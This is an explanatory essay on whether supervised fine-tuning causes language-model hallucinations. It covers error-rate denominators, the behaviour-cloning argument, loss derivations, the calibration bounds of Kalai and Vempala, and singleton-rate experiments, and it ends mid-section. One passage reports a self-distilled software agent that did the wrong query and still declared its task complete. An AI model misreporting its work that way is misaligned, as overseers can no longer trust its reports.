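# How much of language-model hallucination does supervised fine-tuning cause?

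## What does it mean to say fine-tuning causes hallucinations?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, by assigning a probability to every possible next token and choosing one. It answers factual questions fluently whether or not the answer is right, and its false answers are called hallucinations. For example, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

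One common conjecture is that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) causes hallucinations. In SFT, developers train the model to reproduce example answers, some of which contain facts that the model does not know. How much hallucination researchers attribute to SFT depends on which errors they count and what they compare the fine-tuned model with, and they differ on both.

### How developers train a model

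Training starts with pretraining, in which an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that it better predicts each next token in an enormous body of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining for the Olmo 3 model family, whose makers published the data and checkpoints of every stage. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but has had no dedicated training in answering questions. Researchers who want an answer from it therefore usually use few-shot prompting, which means putting a few solved question-and-answer pairs before the new question.

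In SFT, the next stage, developers collect prompts with example answers, written by people or by other language models, and train the base model to give each token of those answers a higher probability. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) used simple question-answer pairs, such as "Where is Paris located?" with "France", and "Where is Benedict located?" with "Hubbard County". Training treats the two pairs alike, although the base model, Google's PaLM 2-S, could not recall where Benedict is. Its guesses included Louisiana, New Mexico and Texas.

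In that experiment, Gekhman and colleagues put every question to the base model with ten different sets of solved examples. For each set, they took one answer by always choosing the most probable token and 16 more with some randomness, for 170 answers in all. A fact is unknown, meaning the model "could not recall" it, if none of the 170 is right. A single right answer makes it known. Because that standard is generous, they also grade known facts by how reliably the model produces them.

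Preference optimisation usually follows SFT, most often as direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains the model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The last of the usual stages is reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own answers, a scoring rule or a second model rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more probable. Everything after pretraining is called post-training, and a model released as an "instruct" or chat model has normally been through all of it.

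Comparing a "base" model with an "instruct" model doesn't always isolate the effect of SFT, because the instruct model may have had a good deal of other training. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), an analysis of the energy that Olmo 3 consumed, the Instruct version went through SFT on reasoning examples, then SFT on instructions, then DPO and reinforcement learning. Another version, RL-Zero, skips SFT and goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Recent base models are also not quite free of SFT-like training. Ettinger and colleagues put instruction data and worked reasoning into a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens, before any SFT, so their base model had already been trained on the kind of material SFT supplies.

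*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) summarises the view that a model acquires its knowledge in pretraining and that later stages mainly teach it format and style. If that is roughly right, SFT can do little to fill gaps in the model's knowledge. It could still change how the model responds to questions that fall in those gaps, in particular whether it abstains (declines to answer).

### Four quantities under one name

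In most research on fine-tuning, a hallucination is a false factual statement that the model presents as true. Researchers test for it by checking whether an answer the model gives without documents or search matches a reference answer. Some researchers object to this definition. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) reserve the word for output that is inconsistent with the training data or the user's input. In their example, a model whose training data end in September 2023 is asked in late 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics and names Tokyo. The answer is false but consistent with the training data, so they call it a factuality error rather than a hallucination. The distinction is sensible because updating the training data would fix this kind of error but might not fix hallucinations. However, it is hard to apply when outsiders cannot inspect the training data, and Tokyo would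 still count as wrong in a study that scores answers against references.

Even with the definition fixed, hallucinations can be counted in several ways. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) describes a test of 4,326 short factual questions in which each answer is graded as correct, incorrect or not attempted. "I don't know" counts as not attempted. A wrong answer counts as incorrect even if the model hedges it, so the incorrect count includes some falsehoods that are not stated confidently.

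Because a question can have three outcomes, an error rate is clear only if its denominator is stated. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the paper by Kalai and colleagues, gives SimpleQA results for two OpenAI models. The top three rows of the table below show those results, and the other two rows are calculated from them by division.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
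|---|---|---|
| Not attempted | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong, of all questions | 26% | 75% |
| Wrong, of questions attempted | 54% | 76% |
| Wrong, of questions not answered correctly | 33% | 99% |

The gap between the models is 49 percentage points when errors are divided by all questions and 22 when they are divided by attempts. The bottom row uses the "hallucination rate" from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 6,000 specialist questions that, unlike SimpleQA, has a separate grade for partly correct answers. By that measure, o4-mini hallucinates on nearly every question it doesn't answer correctly.

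The choice of denominator matters most when a change in training alters how often a model abstains. If a model starts declining a random half of all questions, its wrong answers as a share of all questions fall by half. Its error rate on the questions it attempts stays the same, because it hasn't learned which questions it would get wrong.

Other measures test calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right on 75% of the answers it gives with 75% confidence. "Confidence" can mean the percentage a model states when asked, the share of repeated attempts that give the same answer, or the probability the model computes for the tokens of its answer, and these can differ for the same answer. A common summary of calibration is the expected calibration error. To compute it, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, take the gap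 between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers.

A well-calibrated model can still state many falsehoods. If it makes a hundred guesses with 10% confidence in each and gets ten right, it is perfectly calibrated but has stated ninety falsehoods. Developers still have to make use of the low confidence, by training the model to abstain or by filtering its answers afterwards.

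That is why some researchers single out the confident errors, which slip through any such filter. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, count wrong answers with an average token probability of at least 0.95. The average is a geometric mean: for an answer of $T$ tokens with probabilities $p_1$ to $p_T$,

$$\bar p = (p_1 \, p_2 \cdots p_T)^{1/T}.$$

An answer of four tokens with probability 0.95 each just passes the threshold, though the model gives the whole string a probability of only about 0.81. If training makes the model surer of the same wrong answers, confident errors can multiply while the total number of errors hardly changes. This matters more for the causal question than the exact threshold, which is a convention.

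The last quantity is factual forgetting. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) defines a hallucination as an incorrect answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. This definition excludes questions the model could never answer. The invented birthdays would count only if an earlier version of DeepSeek-V3 had given the correct date. Forgetting can also occur with no change in the overall error rate, because a model can lose fifty correct answers and gain fifty others.

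### Compared with what?

Saying that SFT causes a certain number of errors means that the same model, given the same questions in the same prompt, would have made that many fewer errors without SFT or with some other kind of SFT.

Keeping the prompt the same is difficult because people normally give a base model solved examples and an instruct model a chat message. A plain comparison therefore mixes the effect of training with the effect of prompt format. Huang and colleagues address this by also running the instruct models on the bare prompts that the base models get. But they still compare base models with finished instruct models, which mostly tests post-training as a whole.

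"Without SFT" then leaves a further choice, because at least three baselines are in use.

The obvious comparison is with the base model, which shows what SFT adds to the errors that were already there. But SFT teaches a format, may help the model produce facts it learned in pretraining, and may also introduce facts that are new to it. A net effect near zero could therefore be the sum of a benefit and a harm of similar size.

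To isolate the harm from new facts, Gekhman et al. and Kaplan et al. compare SFT on a mixture of known and unknown facts with SFT on known facts only. Both models learn the format, so the difference between them comes from the unknown facts, at least if the known examples are the same in both runs.

The remaining baseline is SFT that teaches abstention. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, trained models that differed only in the answers attached to the unfamiliar questions: the true answer in one data set, "I don't know" in another. A large difference between two such models would show that the choice of SFT data controls guessing, but not that SFT created the guessing, since the base model may have guessed just as much. This evidence would support calling ordinary SFT the cause only in the sense that it failed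 to teach the model to abstain, a habit the model never had. That failure may still be a good reason to change the data.

The measured loss of accuracy from fine-tuning can depend heavily on the baseline. In one run, Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen 2.5-1.5B, on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions with answers, and tested it on facts held out of the training. Its final accuracy was 2.6 percentage points below where it started, but 7.4 points below the highest accuracy that any of their runs reached during training.

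### Shares that do not add up to 100%

Suppose someone asks a fine-tuned model 1,000 questions. The model has learned the answers to 600 and gives them. It hasn't learned the other 400, so it guesses each time, and every guess is wrong. How much of the 400 errors should we attribute to missing knowledge, and how much to the model's tendency to answer anyway?

Developers could prevent all 400 errors either by giving the model the missing knowledge or by teaching it to say "I don't know" whenever it doesn't know. So missing knowledge and the failure to abstain each account for 100% of the errors. These shares add up to 200% because each error requires both causes.

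Partial remedies show the same thing. Suppose developers teach the model half of the missing facts, which cuts its errors from 400 to 200, and then get it to abstain on half of the questions it still can't answer, which leaves 100. Knowledge seems to have removed 200 errors and abstention 100. If the developers reverse the order, abstention seems to have removed 200 and knowledge 100. Any breakdown of errors by cause would have to assign the overlap arbitrarily.

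The number of errors correctly attributed to ordinary SFT depends on the baseline. Suppose the same imaginary model makes 400 errors on these questions after ordinary SFT, while its base version, prompted with solved examples, makes 390. Compared with the base version, SFT is responsible for 10 errors. If a version fine-tuned only on known facts makes 370, because practice with the format helped, the figure is 30. Compared with a version that has learned to abstain perfectly and makes no errors, it is 400.

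Real models are more complicated than this one. Some guesses are right, so a model that abstains loses a few correct answers, and models also make errors about facts they have learned. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) classifies errors partly by whether a model that gives a false answer under one prompt reliably gives the right one when asked directly. If it does, teaching it more facts would not help with that error. The causes still overlap, but these complications change how much.

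### Five explanations

The literature offers five main explanations, and each places the trouble at a different step.

- The imitation account holds that SFT trains a model to answer whether or not it knows, because it rewards copying answers that rest on knowledge the model lacks.
- An explanation from the pretraining data is that many facts occur too rarely in text for a model to learn them.
- The explanation from calibration is that a base model which fits its training text well must spread probability over plausible statements it cannot tell apart, many of them false.
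- Then there is decoding, the procedure that picks tokens from the model's probabilities: a random draw can land on a false answer even where the true one is more probable.
- Finally, most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", which rewards developers for building models that guess.

All five explanations could be true of the invented birthday. The date may appear once in the training text, or never. The base model may then have spread its probability over the whole calendar, the SFT examples may have contained a specific answer to every question, and random sampling would explain why the date changed from one attempt to the next. OpenAI concedes that benchmarks do not directly cause hallucinations. They affect models only through what developers do, such as choosing the SFT data. An error caused this way counts fully toward both the benchmark explanation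 and the imitation explanation.

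## Why would imitating human answers teach a model to make things up?

In 2021, the AI researcher Leo Gao published *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, a short post about behaviour cloning, which means training a model to give high probability to whatever human experts did in a set of demonstrations. SFT is behaviour cloning with written answers as the demonstrations. Gao's concern is that the expert may have information that the model lacks. An expert who already has the information acts on it without looking it up, so a model that copies the expert won't look it up either. The model has to guess, and it then acts as confidently as if it had the information. Nothing in the output marks the guess, so developers get no warning.

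*From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) describes a model that carries out tasks in software. Researchers trained it to match its own behaviour from runs in which the prompt contained an extra instruction. Without the instruction, the trained model still logged in, ran one block of processing and made the same closing call. But it queried playlists instead of the recommendations the instruction had named, and declared the task complete. This is a single example, and the model was copying itself rather than a person, but it failed in the way Gao described.

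John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied the argument to chatbots in a public lecture at UC Berkeley in April 2023, which Berkeley News released as the podcast episode *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*. According to the news site The Decoder, he described the model's knowledge as a graph of linked facts, and fine-tuning as learning a function on that graph. If a training example asks for the genre of *Star Wars* and the answer, "Sci-Fi", is in the graph, the model learns to answer from the graph. If the example asks for the title of the Han Solo spin-off film and "Solo" isn't in the graph, the model learns to answer without having the fact. Both training answers are correct, so checking the data for errors would not help. Schulman also predicted that small models would hallucinate more after training on ChatGPT's answers, because a small model has less knowledge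 than the one it copies.

Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restated Schulman's argument and limited it to questions that the model has to answer from memory, which excludes requests to summarise a given text or write a story. When a training example contains a fact the model lacks, the model may memorise the question with its answer, which Goldberg considers harmless but not very useful. Or it may generalise, and learn to produce an answer of the right kind even when it lacks the relevant fact. Goldberg writes that the argument "provably holds". That seems too strong, because the argument doesn't show how much a real model memorises and how much it generalises.

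Real training answers do contain facts that the base model lacks. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) split the answers in Open Assistant 1, a crowd-written data set, into individual claims. For each claim that requires factual knowledge, a second model wrote five questions, and the base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, answered each of them twice. A claim counted as known if at least two of the questions drew a matching answer and no more than two drew a contradictory one. By that test, 79.4% of the claims counted as known, so the model couldn't reliably recall about one in five. The share varies with the data and the test. In the short factual questions that Gekhman and colleagues used, 36% of the facts were unknown to PaLM 2-S, even by their generous standard for what counts as known.

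### Why guessing lowers the loss

Training minimises a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts the example answers. In SFT the loss on one example is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the example answer. Suppose the example answer is a specific one. Let $s$ be the probability that the model abstains, and $r$ the probability that its answer, if it gives one, matches the example. Then

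$$-\log p = -\log\big((1-s)\,r\big) = -\log(1-s) - \log r.$$

When a model is asked for the birthday of someone it knows nothing about, the best it can do is guess each day with equal probability, so $r$ is 1/365. Its loss is $\log 730$ (about 6.59 in natural logarithms) if it abstains half the time, and $\log 365$ (about 5.90) if it never abstains. The model can therefore reduce its loss by 0.69 without learning anything about the birthday, just by no longer saying "I don't know".

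The term $-\log(1-s)$ is there for known facts too, but data containing only known facts fit two habits equally well: answering every question, and answering only when the model knows. An unknown fact paired with a specific answer favors the first habit, because a model with the second would abstain and incur a higher loss. Training on known facts alone could still produce a model that always answers, but nothing in such data requires it.

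Kang and colleagues put the argument in a more general form. A model may find it hard to learn the right answer to each unfamiliar question in its training data, but it can easily learn what sort of answer those questions get. They call the result an intelligent "blind guess": the one distribution over answers that gives the lowest total loss on all the unfamiliar examples,

$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_P \sum_{i} -\log P(a_i),$$

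where $a_i$ is the training answer to unfamiliar question $i$. The solution is to copy the frequencies in the data. If a quarter of the unfamiliar questions have "I don't know" as their answer, the blind guess is "I don't know" a quarter of the time. If none do, it is always a specific answer. This is an idealisation, since a real model also uses the wording of the question and will offer a date for a birthday and a town for a birthplace.

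### When the writer doesn't know

Training can also teach a model to withhold what it knows. If the writer answered "I don't know" and the model knows the fact, the loss is $-\log s$, which falls as the model abstains more. Goldberg expects this when developers train one model on another's answers, because the copy may learn to abstain on questions that it could have answered but the original couldn't. In The Decoder's account of Schulman's talk, wrong answers in the training data cause the withholding instead. Gao considers withholding generally less dangerous than making things up, though it wastes resources and may lead people to underestimate the model.

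The earlier example of 1,000 questions shows both effects. The model can answer 600 correctly, and its guesses on the other 400 are always wrong. Suppose the people who write the training answers know 90% of them and write "I don't know" for the rest, and that which questions they can answer is unrelated to which ones the model can answer. The model then can't predict which questions the writers will decline, so it minimizes its loss by giving "I don't know" a probability of 10% on every question. If it samples its answers from those probabilities, it withholds 60 correct answers, abstains on 40 questions it couldn't answer, and invents answers to the other 360.

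| | Right | Invented | Abstains, didn't know | Abstains, knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 600 | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| Writers' gaps unrelated to the model's | 540 | 360 | 40 | 60 |
| Writers' gaps all fall within the model's | 600 | 300 | 100 | 0 |
| Abstains exactly when it doesn't know | 600 | 0 | 400 | 0 |

Because the abstentions in the second row are random, 40% of the attempted answers are still wrong. Writers and models probably tend to lack the same obscure facts, which would help. The third row shows the best case, in which the model lacks every fact that the writers lack and can recognise the questions it can't answer. It still invents 300 answers, because the writers declined only 100 questions and the model needed to decline 400.

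The remedy is to make the training answers match what the model knows instead of what the writers know. Developers can attempt this within SFT by using the tests of a model's knowledge that Gekhman and colleagues and Becker and colleagues used, though these are imperfect. Goldberg was too pessimistic in thinking it impossible because developers don't know what a model knows. He concluded that they must use reinforcement learning, where low scores for invented answers would in the long run teach the model to rely on what it knows or to abstain. According to The Decoder, Schulman gave SFT a larger part, saying that examples can show the model how to express doubt and reinforcement learning can then teach it when to.

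### Calibrated probabilities, false statements

One might object that log loss, which is used in both pretraining and SFT, is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the lowest expected loss by reporting the probabilities its evidence supports. A model that fits the SFT data well should therefore be calibrated, and it is not obvious why a calibrated model would state falsehoods.

The loss depends on the model's whole probability distribution over answers, but the user sees only one answer drawn from it. That answer can easily be false even if the distribution is calibrated. The model will also output a guessed birthday as "3 July", with no mention of the odds, because the people who wrote the training answers knew the dates and had no reason to hedge.

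Gao makes the point with an identity from probability theory,

$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h),$$

where $x$ is the text and $h$ is a fact that the writer knew and the model can't see. To predict the text, the model has to average over the possible values of $h$. Drawing a text from that average gives the same results as first drawing a value of $h$ at random and then writing as someone who knows it to be true.

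Gao's post says that the objective of behaviour cloning "fundamentally does not incentivize calibration". This is true of the confidence a model expresses in its words and actions, which is the post's subject, because the model copies the writer's confidence. The objective does reward calibrated token probabilities, but improving those would not eliminate the guesses. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites a proof by Kalai and Vempala that even calibrated models must hallucinate at some minimum rate on certain classes of facts.

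The reply to the objection has a limit, because log loss favours calibration on average over new questions of the same kind, not on a small set of examples that the model sees repeatedly. Gekhman and colleagues trained for up to 50 passes over the data, by which time the model reproduced every training answer, including those it had not known. A model that has memorised "Hubbard County" no longer spreads probability across several answers, and it might also become too sure of its answers to other questions. But that would be due to overfitting, which is a different mechanism from imitation. On the imitation account alone, we should expect more wrong answers where the model could have abstained, but we have no reason to expect more confident errors or more factual forgetting.

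### Pretraining is imitation too

I find no such easy reply to the objection that pretraining should teach guessing just as well.

A base model learning to predict a biography often doesn't know when the person it describes was born, though the biographer does. Gao accepts this, and considers prompting GPT-3, an early base model, to be behaviour cloning too, with all the demonstration-like text in the pretraining data as the demonstrations.

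A reader who commented on Goldberg's note argued that if developers update all the model's parameters, fine-tuning is "essentially pre-training", which nobody accuses of teaching models to lie, so the model should simply learn that the film is called *Solo*. Becker and colleagues give a reason to doubt this: a model needs a lot of evidence to learn a new fact reliably, and SFT is a comparatively small stage. However, pretraining also provides little evidence for a fact that appears only once or twice in its data, so the difference between the two stages isn't clear-cut.

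SFT clearly narrows the range of responses. Goldberg points out that a base model may continue a question with an answer, more questions, or a remark about why the question matters. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 1*, early post-training moved models to always replying in the style of an answer. Pretraining text presumably also includes many people who admit that they don't know something, often with some clue in the context that such a person is writing. SFT replaces them with a single assistant that nearly always gives an answer.

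How many made-up answers SFT adds depends on how people would otherwise have prompted the base model. If they had given it only a question, it would sometimes have failed to answer, and SFT turns those failures into a mix of correct and made-up answers. If they had first given it solved examples, each with a specific answer, the prompt would already have encouraged a specific answer every time, and SFT may add no made-up answers. The pretraining objection therefore weakens the claim that SFT creates the habit of guessing much more than the claim that different SFT data could break it.

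### What the account predicts

If the account is right, more unknown facts in the SFT data should lead to more invented answers. The effect should level off, since a model that already answers everything can't guess more often. In Kang and colleagues' formula, only the mix of answers attached to unfamiliar examples matters, not the number of examples. A rise in errors would also be weak evidence for the account, because Kaplan and colleagues expect factual forgetting to cause one.

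If models learn to make things up by imitation, their invented answers should resemble the training answers to unfamiliar questions. Kang and colleagues tested this with multiple-choice questions. In one of their data sets, the answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, while those to unfamiliar questions were always B or C. A model trained on it should favour B and C when it meets a new question that it can't answer, a pattern that forgetting alone gives no reason to expect.

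Relabelling the unfamiliar training questions with "I don't know" should teach the model to abstain on new questions it can't answer and still answer the rest. Assigning the same number of "I don't know" labels without regard to familiarity should not have this effect.

Relabelling works only if the model has some internal sign that a question is unfamiliar. Schulman thought models have one, at least for simple questions, and Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that a model's internal activations carry information about whether its answers are accurate. Without such a sign, relabelling all 400 unknown facts in the example would only teach the model to abstain on 40% of questions, whether or not it knew the answer. It would still invent 240 answers and withhold 240 that it knew.

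## How often would a model state falsehoods without fine-tuning?

If a model invents birthdays after pretraining alone, SFT did not cause this behavior, though it may have failed to stop it. Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that we should expect pretraining to produce such falsehoods for some kinds of fact, even when the training text contains no errors. In their analysis, the minimum share of false statements is close to the share of training facts that appear exactly once.

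Their proof concerns arbitrary facts, which no rule connects to other facts. One of their examples is a post reporting that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday. Reading a million posts about other people's lunches doesn't help a model guess hers. Birthdays are arbitrary too. But a model can work out that 17 is less than 252,395 from a rule it has learned, so there is no statistical reason for it to get this wrong.

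### Counting what the model has never read

Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of somebody's birthday, a random sample of everything people write about birthdays. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate, from the sample alone, how likely the next such statement is to concern a person who appears in none of the 1,000, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. The estimate uses the number of singletons, which are facts that appear only once in the sample. If a statement's fact is a singleton, it doesn't appear among the other 999 statements, so the statement is new relative to the rest. If 200 of the statements are singletons, 20% of the sample is new in this sense, and the next statement should be new about 20% of the time.

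The singleton rate, which Kalai and Vempala call the monofact estimate, is therefore

$$\text{sr} = \frac{\text{number of facts that appear exactly once}}{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of statements and not the number of people. The difference can be large. If the other 800 statements concern 100 famous people, eight statements each, then 200 of the 300 people appear only once, which is 67%, but the singleton rate is still 20%.

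### Why calibration forces errors

Kalai and Vempala define calibration for whole statements. A model is calibrated if all the statements to which it gives the same probability have, on average, that probability in real text. Kalai and Vempala avoid a definition based on tokens because old models that predicted each word from the previous two were well calibrated word by word but still wrote mostly gibberish.

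Suppose 20% of future statements will be about people who don't appear in the model's training data. A model that gave such statements no probability would be miscalibrated by 20 percentage points, so a calibrated model must give them about 20%. Because the training data doesn't show which of these statements are true, and each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, nearly all of that 20% goes to false statements.

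In its simplest form, the bound holds with at least 99% probability over the training data:

$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge \text{sr} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible hallucinations}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

The hallucination rate here is the share of statements that are false when the model writes without a prompt. The last term of the bound is small for any large training set. The third term is tiny for lunches, since there are countless possible combinations of food and place for each date. For birthdays it is 300/364, or 82 percentage points, which makes the bound useless for a singleton rate of 20%. The birthday example therefore depends on a later theorem.

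The bound has to account for miscalibration because a model that only repeats sentences from error-free training text never states a falsehood. Such a model gives no probability to facts missing from that text, so its miscalibration is at least 20 points and the bound drops to zero.

The bound also depends on the kind of fact. If half of all lunch posts describe a lunch that no other post mentions, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it writes about. But few references to publications appear only once in the training data, because even papers that nobody cites tend to be listed on their authors' CVs and in several indexes. Kalai and Vempala conclude that there is no statistical reason for a model to invent references, although language models are notorious for it, and suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause.

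### Writing is harder than judging

Kalai and colleagues reached a more general result in 2025 by comparing writing valid text with judging whether a given text is valid, a task they call "Is-It-Valid". They show that a calibrated model that does badly at this task must also write falsehoods.

Split all plausible texts into a set $\mathcal V$ of valid ones and a set $\mathcal E$ of errors. Let $p$ be the distribution of the training text, which contains only valid texts, and $\hat p$ the distribution of the base model. The model's error rate, $\text{err} = \hat p(\mathcal E)$, is the total probability it gives to errors. For the judging test, half of the texts come from $p$ and half are errors picked uniformly at random. The model acts as the judge by accepting every text to which it gives a probability above $1/|\mathcal E|$. If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of texts it misjudges,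 then

$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal V|}{|\mathcal E|} - \delta.$$

The last term, $\delta = |\hat p(\mathcal A) - p(\mathcal A)|$, measures miscalibration at a single threshold. Here $\mathcal A$ is the set of texts the model would accept, and $\delta$ is the gap between how often the model's own output falls in $\mathcal A$ and how often real text does.

The proof takes only a few lines. Since each half of the test has weight 1/2, doubling the misjudgement rate gives

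$$2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} = \big(1 - p(\mathcal A)\big) + \frac{|\mathcal E \cap \mathcal A|}{|\mathcal E|},$$

the share of real text that the judge rejects plus the share of errors that it accepts. Each accepted error has a model probability above $1/|\mathcal E|$, so the second part is no larger than the probability that the model writes an accepted error. The first part exceeds the probability that the model writes a rejected text by at most $\delta$. Some rejected texts are errors. The rest are valid texts with a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal E|$ each, or $|\mathcal V|/|\mathcal E|$ in total. Adding these up and rearranging gives the inequality.

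The judge can do no better than chance on an unseen person's birthday. The proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of the paper that *Nature* published in 2026, treats the date as if it were picked at random after training, since nothing in training depended on it. The expected misjudgement rate on such birthdays is then 1/2, and doubling it gives the whole share of unseen facts.

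### The birthday example

The 2025 paper also allows for prompts and for "I don't know" as a valid reply. For arbitrary facts, with at least 99% probability,

$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \delta - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt N},$$

where $m$ is the number of possible wrong answers to the question that has the fewest. The 2 in the numerator stands for the two valid replies, the right answer and "I don't know".

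Kalai and colleagues give the example of a 20% singleton rate, from which they expect a base model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. With 364 wrong dates per person, the term $2/m$ lowers this minimum by only 0.5 percentage points. The last term depends on the amount of training data. With 100 million examples, it lowers the minimum by another 1.5 points, so a perfectly calibrated model gives a wrong date for at least 18% of all questions. With one million, it lowers the minimum by another 11.8 points instead, to below 8%.

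The supplement also describes a calibrated model that comes close to the minimum, with an error rate of at most 20.1% in the 100-million case. This model memorises every birthday in the training text, including those that appear only once, and guesses at random for everyone else. Its errors therefore all concern people who are missing from the training text, and the singletons only indicate how many such people there are.

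Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that adding more "I don't know" to the pretraining text would not always prevent these errors. The model in their construction abstains on a question as often as the training text does. If writers decline to give a certain person's birthday 10% of the time, the model also declines 10% of the time, even if it has never seen the date and should always decline. In the imitation account, SFT causes the same fault, but a base model can acquire it without SFT.

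The theorem also assumes that people ask about topics in the same proportions as the training text covers them. The error rate will be higher if they ask disproportionately about obscure people, and lower if they ask mostly about celebrities.

### What miscalibration would change

Kalai and colleagues give a simple reason to expect $\delta$ to be small after pretraining. Suppose we multiply the probability of every accepted text by a factor $s$ and rescale so that the total is still 1. The slope of the pretraining loss with respect to $s$ has magnitude $\delta$ at $s=1$. If $\delta$ is not zero, this crude adjustment would lower the loss, and training a flexible model for long enough should already have made it.

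Their direct evidence is weaker. It is a graph from OpenAI showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. Kalai and Vempala, discussing the same graph, acknowledge that choosing between A, B, C and D is not the same as generating a fact.

To see what a miscalibrated base model would do, suppose it gets 1,000 birthday questions, 200 of them about people it has never read about, and its training text contains no abstentions. The table gives $\delta$ and the expected number of wrong answers for five imaginary models.

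| How the model answers | Wrong, of 1,000 | $\delta$ |
|---|---|---|
| Recalls the 800, guesses evenly over the year for the 200 | 199 | 0 |
| Guesses evenly over the year for all 1,000 | 997 | 0 |
| Recalls the 800, abstains on the 200 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Recalls the 800, gives one date with certainty for each of the 200 | 199 | 0.2 |
| Recalls 700, misremembers 100 with certainty, guesses evenly for the 200 | 299 | 0.1 |

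The second model is perfectly calibrated and almost always wrong, so calibration sets a minimum for errors but no maximum. Miscalibration can remove errors, as in the third row, or come with extra ones, as in the fifth. In the fourth row, it leaves the total unchanged but makes the model confident in all 199 errors.

Other causes can raise the rate above the minimum. Real training text contains falsehoods, which models repeat. Some models are also poorly suited to a task even when they have all the facts they need. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered "2" or "3" in each of ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, correctly counted one D.

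The theorems don't imply that a finished system must hallucinate. A program that answered questions using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. It would be a badly calibrated model of text, but a question-answering system doesn't need to model text well. The theorems don't explain why released models still guess, which Kalai and colleagues attribute largely to benchmarks.

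They also don't establish the singleton rate of real training data. The 20% for birthdays and the half for lunches are both assumed. Kalai and Vempala note that developers make an effort to remove duplicates from their data. They also note that in many collections a roughly constant fraction of items appears exactly once, however large the collection gets, so more data won't necessarily eliminate the problem.

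### Experiments with the singleton rate

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They started with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before. Each model trained on 10,000 film facts, each listing an actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year, and then generated 10,000 more. The researchers counted any false combination as a hallucination.

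As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of hallucinations rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. This supports the theory's prediction that hallucinations increase with the singleton rate, but the increase is only half what a calibrated model should show. The result is still consistent with the theorem, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also grew with the singleton rate. The singleton rate alone therefore predicts a model's error rate poorly when its calibration is unknown.

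Deliberately worsening calibration could also reduce hallucination. When Miao and Kearns double-counted 312 training examples (about 6% of the data in that test), hallucinations fell by half in some cases. The extra weight moved probability towards facts the model had seen and away from the uncertain combinations where falsehoods are common.

They then fine-tuned transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on 10,000 invented biographies, with singleton rates between 15.5% and 99.8%. They used two sizes each of T5 and GPT-2, both older models. Lower singleton rates again went with fewer hallucinations. In the smaller T5 model, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut the hallucination rate by roughly 40%. The model's accuracy when prompted for a specific fact stayed about the same, though it would have kept improving slowly without the repetition.

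In both GPT-2 models, however, the same late repetition increased hallucinations, and only early repetition reduced them, by 8–10%. Current chat models are built more like GPT-2 than like T5, so the 40% figure may not apply to them.

These transformer experiments varied the fine-tuning data but not the original pretraining data, so they are indirect evidence about base models. However, the fine-tuning used plain biographies instead of questions with answers and minimised the same next-token loss as pretraining, so it is reasonable to treat the experiments as small-scale pretraining, though on far fewer and more uniform facts.

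### Confidence about strangers

A base model that is calibrated on average could still be overconfident about people who don't appear in its training data. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) looked for this by training small transformers, with 44 million parameters, from scratch on invented biographies. Each person had a unique name and six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer.

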